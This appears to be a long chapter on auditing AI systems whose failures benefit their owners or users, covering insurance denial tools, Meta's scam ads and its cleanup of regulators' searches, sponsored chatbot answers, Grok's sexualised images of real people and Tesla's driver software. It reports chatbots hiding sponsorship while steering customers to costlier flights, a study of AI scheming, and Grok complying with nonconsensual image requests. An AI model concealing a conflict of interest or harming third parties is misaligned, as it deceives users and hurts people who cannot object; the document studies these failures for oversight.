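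The next step is to compare errors that save the tool's owner money with errors that cost it money. Honest errors need not favour one side, so a tool whose mistakes mostly save its owner money deserves a closer look. The comparison should use error rates rather than totals. Suppose experts review 1,000 requests for care and conclude that the insurer should have approved 850 and refused 150.

| | Wrongly refused, out of 850 | Wrongly approved, out of 150 |
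|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 34 (4%) | 6 (4%) |
| Insurer B | 68 (8%) | 3 (2%) |

Insurer A wrongly refuses far more requests than it wrongly approves, but only because it receives more valid requests than invalid ones. Its error rates for the two are equal, while Insurer B's error rates favour the insurer. Even with equal rates, Insurer A gains $280,000 from its errors if each request is worth $10,000, because it withheld 34 payments it owed and made 6 it did not owe.

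Unequal error rates can also have a good explanation. A cancer screening tool should raise false alarms rather than miss tumours. An inspector should ask whether the deployer chose the imbalance openly and whom it protects. It can also help to check what the deployer counts as a mistake. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, when CVS tested a model designed to maximise approvals, it used the label "Mistake" approvals for cases it thought it should have refused. An inspector who finds a count of mistaken approvals should also ask for the count of mistaken refusals.

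Decisions where the same business has the opposite interest are even more revealing. UnitedHealth also runs health plans for large employers that pay their workers' claims themselves. Six of these employers, including Kraft Heinz and Ralph Lauren, sued it in October 2026, alleging improper approvals and undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). They have not yet proved their allegations, and the case is not about AI. But if a company's errors tended to be refusals when it paid and approvals when a client paid, poor accuracy alone would be unlikely to explain them.

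Appeals provide a cheaper check, but they cover only the refusals that patients appeal. At the rates the HHS Office of Inspector General found, 1,000 requests for nursing facility admission lead to 120 refusals, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. Nobody tests the other 98 refusals. Assuming every reversal corrected an error, about 17 per cent of all refusals were wrong if those 98 were correct, and 95 per cent if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Reviewing a random sample of the 98 would narrow that range.

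The same gap explains the misleading claim that nH Predict, an AI, has a 90 per cent error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes social media posts that make this claim. The lawsuit's 90 per cent figure is the share of refusals reversed among those that patients appealed, not the error rate across all decisions.

A very high reversal rate may mean that an insurer gives way whenever someone objects. Becker's Payer Issues reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of the nursing facility refusals that were appealed. Giving way costs an insurer little if most patients never appeal.

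Reversal rates from different sources also need to be compared with care. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of appealed refusals across all types of care in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* gives a figure of 67 per cent for 2025. The fall may not reflect a change in insurers' behaviour, because the later figure comes from data that insurers now have to publish themselves, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* covers insurers with 69 per cent of Medicare Advantage members.

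The inspector can also compare outcomes before and after the deployer adopted the tool. UnitedHealthcare's refusals more than doubled in two years, but the pandemic and policy changes happened in the same period. Humana's refusals for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54 per cent after training sessions for its human reviewers, and the Senate staff could not establish how much Humana used predictive tools.

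A comparison group helps to separate these causes. UnitedHealth told the court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for long-term acute care hospitals or inpatient rehabilitation. In June 2024, naviHealth refused 73 per cent of requests for the former and 68 per cent for the latter, so it does not need nH Predict to refuse care. To isolate the tool's effect, an inspector would compare the change in refusals after 2019 in nursing facilities with the change in these other settings. For rents, a similar comparison could understate the harm, because landlords without the software may raise their rents when their neighbours do.

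| Check | Records needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Every decision, the evidence behind it and the tool's output | Deployer; hospitals or clinics have some of the evidence |
| Errors in both directions | Expert verdicts on approvals and refusals, and the money at stake | Inspector produces the verdicts; deployer has the amounts |
| Reversals | Each appeal, its date, its result and the reason | Deployer and outside appeal bodies; regulators may have totals |
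| Before and after | Decisions from before adoption, dates of software changes, projected savings and staff targets | Deployer; developer has the software history |

A lawsuit can open many of these records, but slowly. More than two years after the patients sued, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over nursing facility policies dating back to 2017. UnitedHealth had wanted to withhold everything from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. Withholding those records would have ruled out a comparison of the periods before and after the tool was introduced. The court also ordered the company to produce projected savings, evaluations of the staff who recommend care, and its AI Review Board's documents on the tool. It did not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code. All four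 checks rely on decisions and their results, so that exclusion matters less.

A regulator could avoid the wait by collecting these records routinely. The health department's watchdog recommended that Medicare's administrators gather data on each request, including which contractor handled it. The administrators did not explicitly agree.

### What the developer can see

A company that supplies a general-purpose model to insurers, landlords and clinics might be able to run these checks itself, but how much it can see depends on how each deployer uses the model.

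| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access through the developer's servers | The deployer's instructions, inputs and outputs, usually stored for a limited time | Samples of the text, if the contract and privacy rules allow it |
| Zero retention, where the developer agrees not to store the text | The text only while processing it, then usage totals and perhaps automated warnings | Automated checks during processing, and tests on invented cases |
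| Open weights, where the deployer downloads the model and runs it elsewhere | Normally nothing | The original model, which the deployer may have altered |

Even ordinary access leaves out the most important information. A developer might read a well-written recommendation to refuse care without learning whether the insurer followed it, whether the patient appealed or whether the full medical file supported it. The developer can still look for suspicious instructions, such as a standing order to search for reasons to refuse. It can also test the model with pairs of invented cases in which the evidence is equally uncertain, but the deployer would gain from a refusal in one and an approval in the other. If the model favours the deployer both times, the developer has found a problem without reading any customer's file.

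Developers can also inspect the data that deployers use to customise their models. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's customisation service, its safety checks rejected the election material. El and Zou found no comparable limits on training a model to sell products or attract attention. A filter based on sensitive topics will miss failures whose only warning sign is that they make money.

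The developer also has commercial reasons not to check its customers. They pay for confidentiality and may leave if the developer questions their decisions. A deployer that dislikes scrutiny can switch to an open-weight model, whose use the developer cannot see. Finding a problem may also expose the developer to lawsuits if it then does too little. Full access does not solve this. For example, NaviHealth, which built nH Predict, belongs to an insurer that saves money when stays are shorter.

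Companies that insure businesses against lawsuits may want developers to check those businesses more closely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these insurers work with model developers to track how policyholders use AI and monitor their safeguards. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so each could compare many businesses in the same trade. The insurers would have a financial reason to act on what they learned, because they pay when a policyholder loses in court. But they pay only when somebody brings a claim, so they lose nothing when a patient never contests a wrongful refusal.

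## Checking platforms whose advertisers gain, and reading their published figures

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, trains and runs the models that choose which ads people see. As both developer and deployer, it has records that a company supplying a model to insurers or clinics would lack, including every ad, its price and any complaints about it. But Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertisers, and some of them are scammers. When a scam ad works, the scammer gains, Meta keeps the advertising fee, and the person who clicked loses money, which makes them an affected party, though Meta would call them a user.

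### Scam advertising at Meta

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces Reuters articles from November and December 2025 that draw on internal Meta documents. In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1 per cent of its revenue for the year, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but would not give it. Another document put revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year, or about 4 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue.

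Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company bans an advertiser only if the estimate reaches 95 per cent. If leaving one fraudster in business does harm H and banning one honest advertiser does harm B, then banning an advertiser whose chance of fraud is p does less harm on average when pH > (1 − p)B. At 95 per cent, the two sides are equal when B is 19 times H, so someone who chose this threshold by weighing the two harms would consider one mistaken ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. Meta may have chosen the threshold in another way. An inspector should ask how, because Meta loses a paying customer when it bans an honest advertiser, while a missed fraudster mostly harms other people.

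Since 2024, suspected advertisers below the threshold have had to pay more to win Meta's auctions for ad space, an arrangement Meta calls "penalty bids". In Meta's reply, Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. This can be true while Meta keeps most of the money from these advertisers. For example, if a hypothetical 30 per cent price increase led them to buy 25 per cent fewer ads, Meta's revenue from them would fall by only 2.5 per cent (1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975).

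In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would lose more than 0.15 per cent of total revenue, or about $135 million. The limit covered honest ads blocked by mistake as well as scams. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. It was about 4 per cent of the $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from the scam ads it thought carried higher legal risk.

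Complaints did not make up for the weak enforcement. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent. The company hoped to reduce that to 75 per cent. Reuters prints no specific reply to the 96 per cent figure, but Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. His figure covers ads, not messages, so it neither confirms nor refutes the staff estimate. Platformer's article *Meta has a scam problem* leaves out "a week", which makes about five million reports a year look like 100,000 in total.

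In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because the impersonations could upset advertisers and public figures. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders kept their accounts despite more than 500 strikes.

Meta's business in China suggests how much more it could have done. Chinese advertisers spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of this paid for scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta also chose to start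 admitting new Chinese ad agencies again, which may have contributed to the rise.

### How the models took part

People devised and paid for these scams, so much of the harm is misuse. But Meta's models helped the scams spread. Its ad-delivery system is designed to show people ads that interest them, so someone who clicks on one scam ad is likely to see more. The system can do this from a record of clicks alone, without any information about fraud.

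Ad delivery can also move a scam from one country to another. When Taiwan made Meta verify advertisers' identities, Meta's ad system showed the blocked ads more often in the other countries those advertisers had chosen. Staff wrote that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted" and that the harm would move with it. A regulator in Taiwan would see an improvement, partly at the expense of people elsewhere.

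Other models help write the ads. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested Meta's rules with ads in which he asked whether people wanted to earn 10 per cent a week on their money. Meta's Advantage+ tool offered ten AI-generated variants. One included the phrase "a steady weekly income with our proven system", though Horwitz had no system. He refused the variants, partly because some contained false claims. His original ads still reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries. Meta said it would review the agencies that had placed them.

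Meta had also offered to run all the variants and spend more of Horwitz's money on whichever performed best. Under this arrangement, a false promise that attracts more clicks than an honest one gets more of the budget. El and Zou's experiment imitated this kind of selection by training models on the messages an audience preferred.

An inspector with access to Meta's records could check the fraud estimates by sorting advertisers into bands by their estimated chance of fraud, such as 70 to 80 per cent and 80 to 90 per cent. Experts would examine a random sample from each band. If nearly all the advertisers in the 70 to 80 per cent band are fraudsters, the software's estimates are too low. If the estimates are accurate, the revenue from each band shows what Meta would give up by lowering its threshold. To check the writing tool, the inspector could submit invented ads, some honest and some dubious,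 and count how many of the tool's variants add a false claim.

### Lawsuits and official action in 2026

Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026. The county's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* argues that Meta should reject ads it already considers probable scams instead of charging extra for them. This would also block some honest advertisers, because about 20 of every 100 advertisers with an 80 per cent chance of fraud are honest. Meta could instead hold these advertisers' ads until they prove who they are. It has estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools.

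The county also alleges that Meta can raise the 95 per cent threshold to meet revenue targets. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning it believes the claim but does not yet have direct proof.

In September, three people who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams sued Meta over ads on Facebook and Instagram (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case. The state alleges that Meta helped to create scam ads and aim them at the people most likely to respond (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026).

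The county and the state both rely on the Reuters articles, so their cases add little independent evidence so far. That could change if the courts order Meta to hand over documents.

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms, carried out its own investigation and on 3 December 2026 preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect people from scam ads, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Millions of deceptive ads had appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission used Meta's answers to its questions, outside evidence and complaints from regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria. A European consumer group had also sent evidence and asked the Commission to move faster, according to BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*.

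Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Any fine may be well below that maximum. In internal documents, Meta anticipated penalties of no more than $1 billion, far less than it earned from high-risk scam ads in six months.

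### How Meta cleaned up the searches regulators made

Outsiders can look for scam ads in the Ad Library, a public database that Meta launched in 2018. Japanese regulators were doing this in 2024, and Meta feared they would require it to verify all its advertisers. According to another article on The Pulitzer Prizes' page, Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

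Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator welcomed the drop, and Japan did not require verification. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries. It also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default and Meta's systems rechecked any ads a search returned.

Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. The removals did protect people from those ads, but the drop in search results greatly exaggerates the benefit if staff concentrate on the ads that regulators are likely to find.

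Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta's staff delete those 500 and do nothing else, the same searches will find none, although 95 per cent of the scam ads are still running. The searches were a useful sample only while Meta treated the ads they found like any others.

A regulator can guard against this by keeping some search terms secret. It could draw up a long list, split it at random and use only one half in its regular searches. After a few months it would run the other half once and save the results before Meta could delete anything. If scam ads have nearly vanished from the regular searches but are still common in the new ones, Meta has probably cleaned up the results it expected the regulator to check. The regulator then needs new secret terms, because Meta can record those used in the second search.

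Volunteers can provide another check by recording the ads in their own feeds, as long as Meta does not know who they are. Researchers with legal access to a platform's data could sample from all its ads, including those no search would find.

### Reading a transparency report

A transparency report is a company's published account of how it enforces its rules. It usually gives the number of posts, ads or accounts the company removed, which measures the company's activity. Prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks the rules, measures how much harmful material still gets through. Suppose scammers submit 100 million ads one year and a platform removes 80 million. The next year they submit 200 million and it removes 140 million. Removals rise by 75 per cent, but the number of scam ads that get through triples, from 20 million to 60 million.

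Meta's published removals are hard to interpret because, as Platformer points out, no platform publishes how common scams are. Meta said in early November 2025 that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far that year, and in October 2026 that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. The monthly rate is almost the same, since the second figure covers about two more months. Platformer compares the 134 million with the 415 million scam ads that Google removed in 2024 and suggests that Meta is doing worse, but Google may receive more scam ads or count them differently.

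The percentage of a company's revenue that comes from harmful ads can fall while the amount it earns from them rises, if its total revenue grows fast enough. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 5.8 per cent in 2027. But its total revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025. If it grows as fast in each of the next two years, Meta could meet its target and still earn about $17.4 billion from these ads in 2027, compared with $16.6 billion in 2024.

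Two companies can also use different denominators for figures that sound alike. Stone said that 70 per cent of Meta's revenue comes from advertisers it considers verified, while Google said it had verified more than 90 per cent of its advertisers. A few large verified advertisers could provide most of Meta's revenue even if most of its advertisers were unverified.

The company also decides what counts as a violation. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and its staff concluded that only 23 per cent broke its rules. The rest included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies. Staff said these scams broke the spirit of the policy but not the letter, so a report that counted only violations would omit them.

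A fall in user reports is also ambiguous, because the number of reports depends on both the number of incidents and the share that people report. Meta's 58 per cent fall in reports of scam ads could mean that there were 58 per cent fewer incidents, or that incidents continued as before while the share reported fell from, say, 10 per cent to 4.2 per cent. People may stop reporting if nothing happens when they do, or they may fail to recognise more convincing scams. The European Commission also provisionally found that Meta did not give people adequate tools for reporting scam ads.

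Meta may well have reduced scams, and some internal documents describe successful efforts to do so. A random sample of the ads people saw, checked the same way each year, would be much better evidence than the number of reports. Random sampling would also be better evidence for the tests of penalty bids, which used scam reports to measure success.

Banks and police have records that Meta cannot edit. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 per cent of payment-scam losses in 2023, and Singapore's police reported that more than 90 per cent of social media fraud victims there had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. These shares partly reflect how many people use Meta's services, and some victims never go to their bank or the police, but the records are still useful for checking trends. If user reports halved while losses from scams that began on Facebook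 stayed the same, the reporting rate would probably have fallen.

| Published figure | Why it can mislead | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads removed | It can rise because scammers submit more | The share of ad views that are scams, from a random sample |
| Share of revenue from banned ads | It can fall because other revenue grows | The amount in dollars and the number of views |
| Share of advertising that is verified | The company may divide by revenue or by advertisers | Both shares, and what "verified" means |
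| User reports of scams | It can fall because people stop reporting | Losses recorded by banks and police |
| Scam ads found in a public library | The company can clean up the searches it expects | Results for search terms it has not seen |

### Digital Services Act reports

The Digital Services Act, the EU law behind the Commission's case, makes platforms publish many of these figures. Article 15 requires them to report how many notices they received about illegal content, what they removed on their own initiative and how accurate their automated systems are. It does not require them to report prevalence.

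A company might report that 98 per cent of its automated removals were correct, even though its software missed most of the scams. An accuracy figure calculated only from removals does not count the scams the software failed to remove.

The largest platforms must also assess and publicly report the risks their services create. The Commission found that the risk from scam ads stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual reports for Facebook and Instagram. Anyone can make the same comparison by checking what a company wrote about one risk each year, what it promised to do, and whether it later reported a measured result. If the risk stays the same while the list of measures grows, the measures are probably not working.

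EU law also makes it harder to hide a clean-up like the one in Japan. Under Article 39, the largest platforms must keep a record of each ad in a public library for a year after they last showed it. If a platform removes an ad for breaking the rules, it must delete the ad's content from the library but record the removal and the reason. A regulator can therefore count removed ads as well as active ones.

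### Misuse reports from AI companies

AI companies' reports on misuse are harder to interpret, because they often describe selected cases. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025, for example, describes a criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Such cases help other companies recognise the methods, but they are a poor guide to how common misuse is, because they include only misuse that Anthropic detected and chose to publish. If a later report contained twice as many cases, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more.

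Victims and police may be able to confirm a particular attack, but outsiders cannot check the overall rate of misuse without access to the conversations. A more useful report would say how many conversations the company sampled at random, how it defined misuse and how many cases it found. OpenAI's figure for signs of suicidal planning concerns a different problem, but it is at least a share of a stated group, ChatGPT's weekly users. The choice of group matters, because the same problem would probably look much smaller as a share of all messages.

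### Sponsored answers in chatbots

Advertising in a chatbot is harder to check than an ad on Facebook, because an ordinary answer can favour a sponsor without looking like an ad. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested how 23 models handle this conflict of interest in *Ads in AI Chatbots* (2026). Each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking website. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes and users do not normally see, named three sponsoring airlines for the model to prioritise. A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai.

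The model had to choose between a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 and a similar unsponsored one costing $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at these prices it costs between 1.7 and 3 times as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 per cent of customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poorer.

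In a second test, the customer named the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. When they did, they left out the sponsorship in 65 per cent of cases on average, and prices in 21 per cent. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been relatively reluctant to recommend the sponsored flight, concealed the sponsorship 98 per cent of the times it mentioned that flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about features such as cost, flight time or stops, so checking the answers for factual errors would not have revealed the problem.

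The models favoured sponsors because the prompt told them to, and deployers generally want models to follow instructions. But the prompt did not tell them to conceal or disclose the sponsorship, so adding a sentence that requires disclosure might solve much of the concealment problem.

A deployer would still have to test the new wording. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90 per cent of the time. Models released since then may behave differently.

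Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly since then. When OpenAI announced the ads in January, it said it would label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. Wu and colleagues tested a different arrangement, so their percentages do not measure how often ChatGPT favours advertisers. They are more relevant to shopping and travel assistants whose deployers earn commission on what they recommend.

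A user can look for a cheaper flight elsewhere and can notice a labelled ad, an alternative they did not ask for or a missing price, but they cannot see the system prompt, the commission or the answer a richer customer would have received. Somebody who is happy with an expensive flight has no reason to complain. A public ad library would not help much, because it contains ads and not ordinary answers.

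Outsiders can look for favouritism by asking the same questions many times. If a service has a free version with ads and a paid version without them, a tester can compare how often each recommends the companies that advertise. The two versions may use different models, so the tester should also track similar companies that do not advertise, and ask the questions before and after a company starts an ad campaign. A deployer controls the prompt, so it can run a cleaner test by changing only which company the prompt names as the sponsor and seeing whether the recommendations change.

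## Finding failures that users like

Users can also gain from a model's failures, and then they rate the failed answers well. Sometimes the failure harms somebody else, as when a user asks a model to make a nude image from a stranger's photo and it does. In other cases the failure harms users who enjoy the answer anyway, such as someone whose bad business plan the model praises.

Developers often judge a model by satisfaction scores, such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, and by the number of complaints. Both come mostly from users. The stranger in the photo can't rate an answer in somebody else's conversation, and may not know that the picture exists. A model could therefore have a perfect score while harming other people every day.

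When a model's failure harms the user, the person rating the response is the one harmed, but they lack the information to judge it. For example, someone with a bad business plan might rate the model's praise for it within a minute, then lose money on the plan a year later.

### Grok's images of real people

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, so the same group both developed and deployed the model. Grok has an account on X, and anyone who mentions it in a reply gets a public answer. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to alter photos of real people.

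For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images it made between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud found that just over half of the images showed someone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and about four-fifths of those people appeared to be women. Only 6 per cent of all the images showed a recognisable public figure. Some teenagers had posted photos of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users then asked for sexual or degrading versions. Grok complied in every such example Bouchaud lists.

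In 97.5 per cent of replies that mentioned Grok, somebody other than the author of the original post had called on it. This figure covers all kinds of requests, not only those for images, but it shows how easily one person could use Grok on another person's post.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the New York Times, reported two outside groups' estimates of the number of sexualised images. An analytics company that collects posts from X supplied the newspaper's total of 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

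| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in swimwear or underwear |
| How they counted | Two AI models, with manual checks of a selection | AI-assisted analysis |
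| Share that counted | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

The estimates differ mainly because of what each group counted and how cautiously it counted. Sampling error explains very little of the gap, because a random sample of 20,000 images estimates a share of 65 per cent to within one percentage point. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's calculation, which scales up 12,995 sexualised images in the sample to about three million.

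The Center's estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled them up to about 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't include errors in judging people's ages. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That wording treats the middle of the range as a minimum, and it treats "sexualised images of children", a research category, as a legal one.

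During this period, on 6 January, X's head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, so his post does not prove that they caused the surge, but a manager who watched only engagement would have seen a success.

On 8 January, X restricted image creation by Grok's account to users who paid for certain features. The number of images fell sharply, but everyone who could still make them through the account was a paying customer. The following week, X said it would stop the account from putting real people in revealing clothing.

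### What regulators did about Grok

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It demanded information from the company. It also planned to audit X and Grok itself in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. An audit like this does not need a victim to come forward, though X may have changed Grok before the audit began.

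The investigation has moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content in October and had not yet issued even a provisional decision. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission announced a separate investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That case was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Readers of such reports should check them against a list of the platform's current features, because a company can leave out the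 feature that causes the harm.

### The same image in a private chat

Researchers could count Grok's images because its account posted them in public. X's January restrictions applied to that account but not to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Nobody outside the company could sample those images. The person pictured would usually learn of an image only if the user shared it, and could not use any legal remedy without knowing about it.

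British law had a similar gap. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act generally does not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or other users can see it. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. If all of Grok's users had made their images in the app, fewer people would have seen them, which might have reduced the harm to the people shown, but the public count would have been close to zero no matter how many images there were.

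Collecting conversations that users choose to publish does not fill this gap. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots of AI conversations and links to them. They examined 183,420 transcripts and found 698 incidents related to "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal its users or developers did not intend. The method is quick and needs no help from AI companies, but it relies on posts by people who want to raise concern, which excludes users who are pleased with what the model did.

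Nine Reuters journalists tested the private service without waiting for a victim. They gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person shown was a colleague, friend or stranger who had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases in which it complied, the journalists had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

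Grok would usually make the picture even when the user said outright that the subject had not consented. Because the journalists chose the requests, the percentages do not measure how often ordinary users made such images. The fall from 82 to 67 per cent is weak evidence that xAI had improved Grok between the rounds, since samples this small could differ by that much by chance.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned "nudification" systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the version negotiators agreed in May covers both systems built to make nudified images and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them. This approach suits tools used in private better than a ban on sharing the images would, since an inspector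 can test a system's safeguards without finding a victim. Enforcement may be uneven at first, as 81 members of the European Parliament said Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

### Cars that roll through stop signs

Driver-assistance software can also benefit its user while putting other people at risk. A car that speeds or rolls through a stop sign gets its owner home sooner, while pedestrians and other drivers bear much of the danger. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to pay attention and take over when necessary.

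In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a test version of this software was designed to let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour when it detected nobody nearby. Tesla told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, that it knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims related to the feature. Drivers had little reason to ask for a repair, and a regulator that waited for crashes would have had nothing to act on.

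NHTSA opened a wider investigation in October 2025, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the case, lists violations such as driving through red lights, drawn from owner complaints, crash reports that manufacturers must file, and media reports. Reuters (2025) counted 58 reports at that stage, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 manufacturer crash reports and 4 media reports, according to a letter it sent to Tesla.

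More than three-quarters of those reports were complaints, so users do sometimes report this software. They do so because a car that enters a junction on a red light may kill its own driver, a risk that far outweighs the few seconds gained. The Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3* reproduces the agency's summary of one group of cases, in which 18 complaints described cars that failed to stop fully or stay stopped at a red light, or misread the signal. An owner whose car rolls slowly through an empty junction is not frightened, and so has less reason to complain.

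The other two sources miss many of the same failures. Manufacturers' crash reports cover only crashes, so they leave out the pedestrian who jumped out of the way in time. They can also arrive late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA questions Tesla about numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. The media reports that NHTSA cites are reviews and test drives in MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes. Those writers were looking for faults, unlike an owner driving to work, but they were few.

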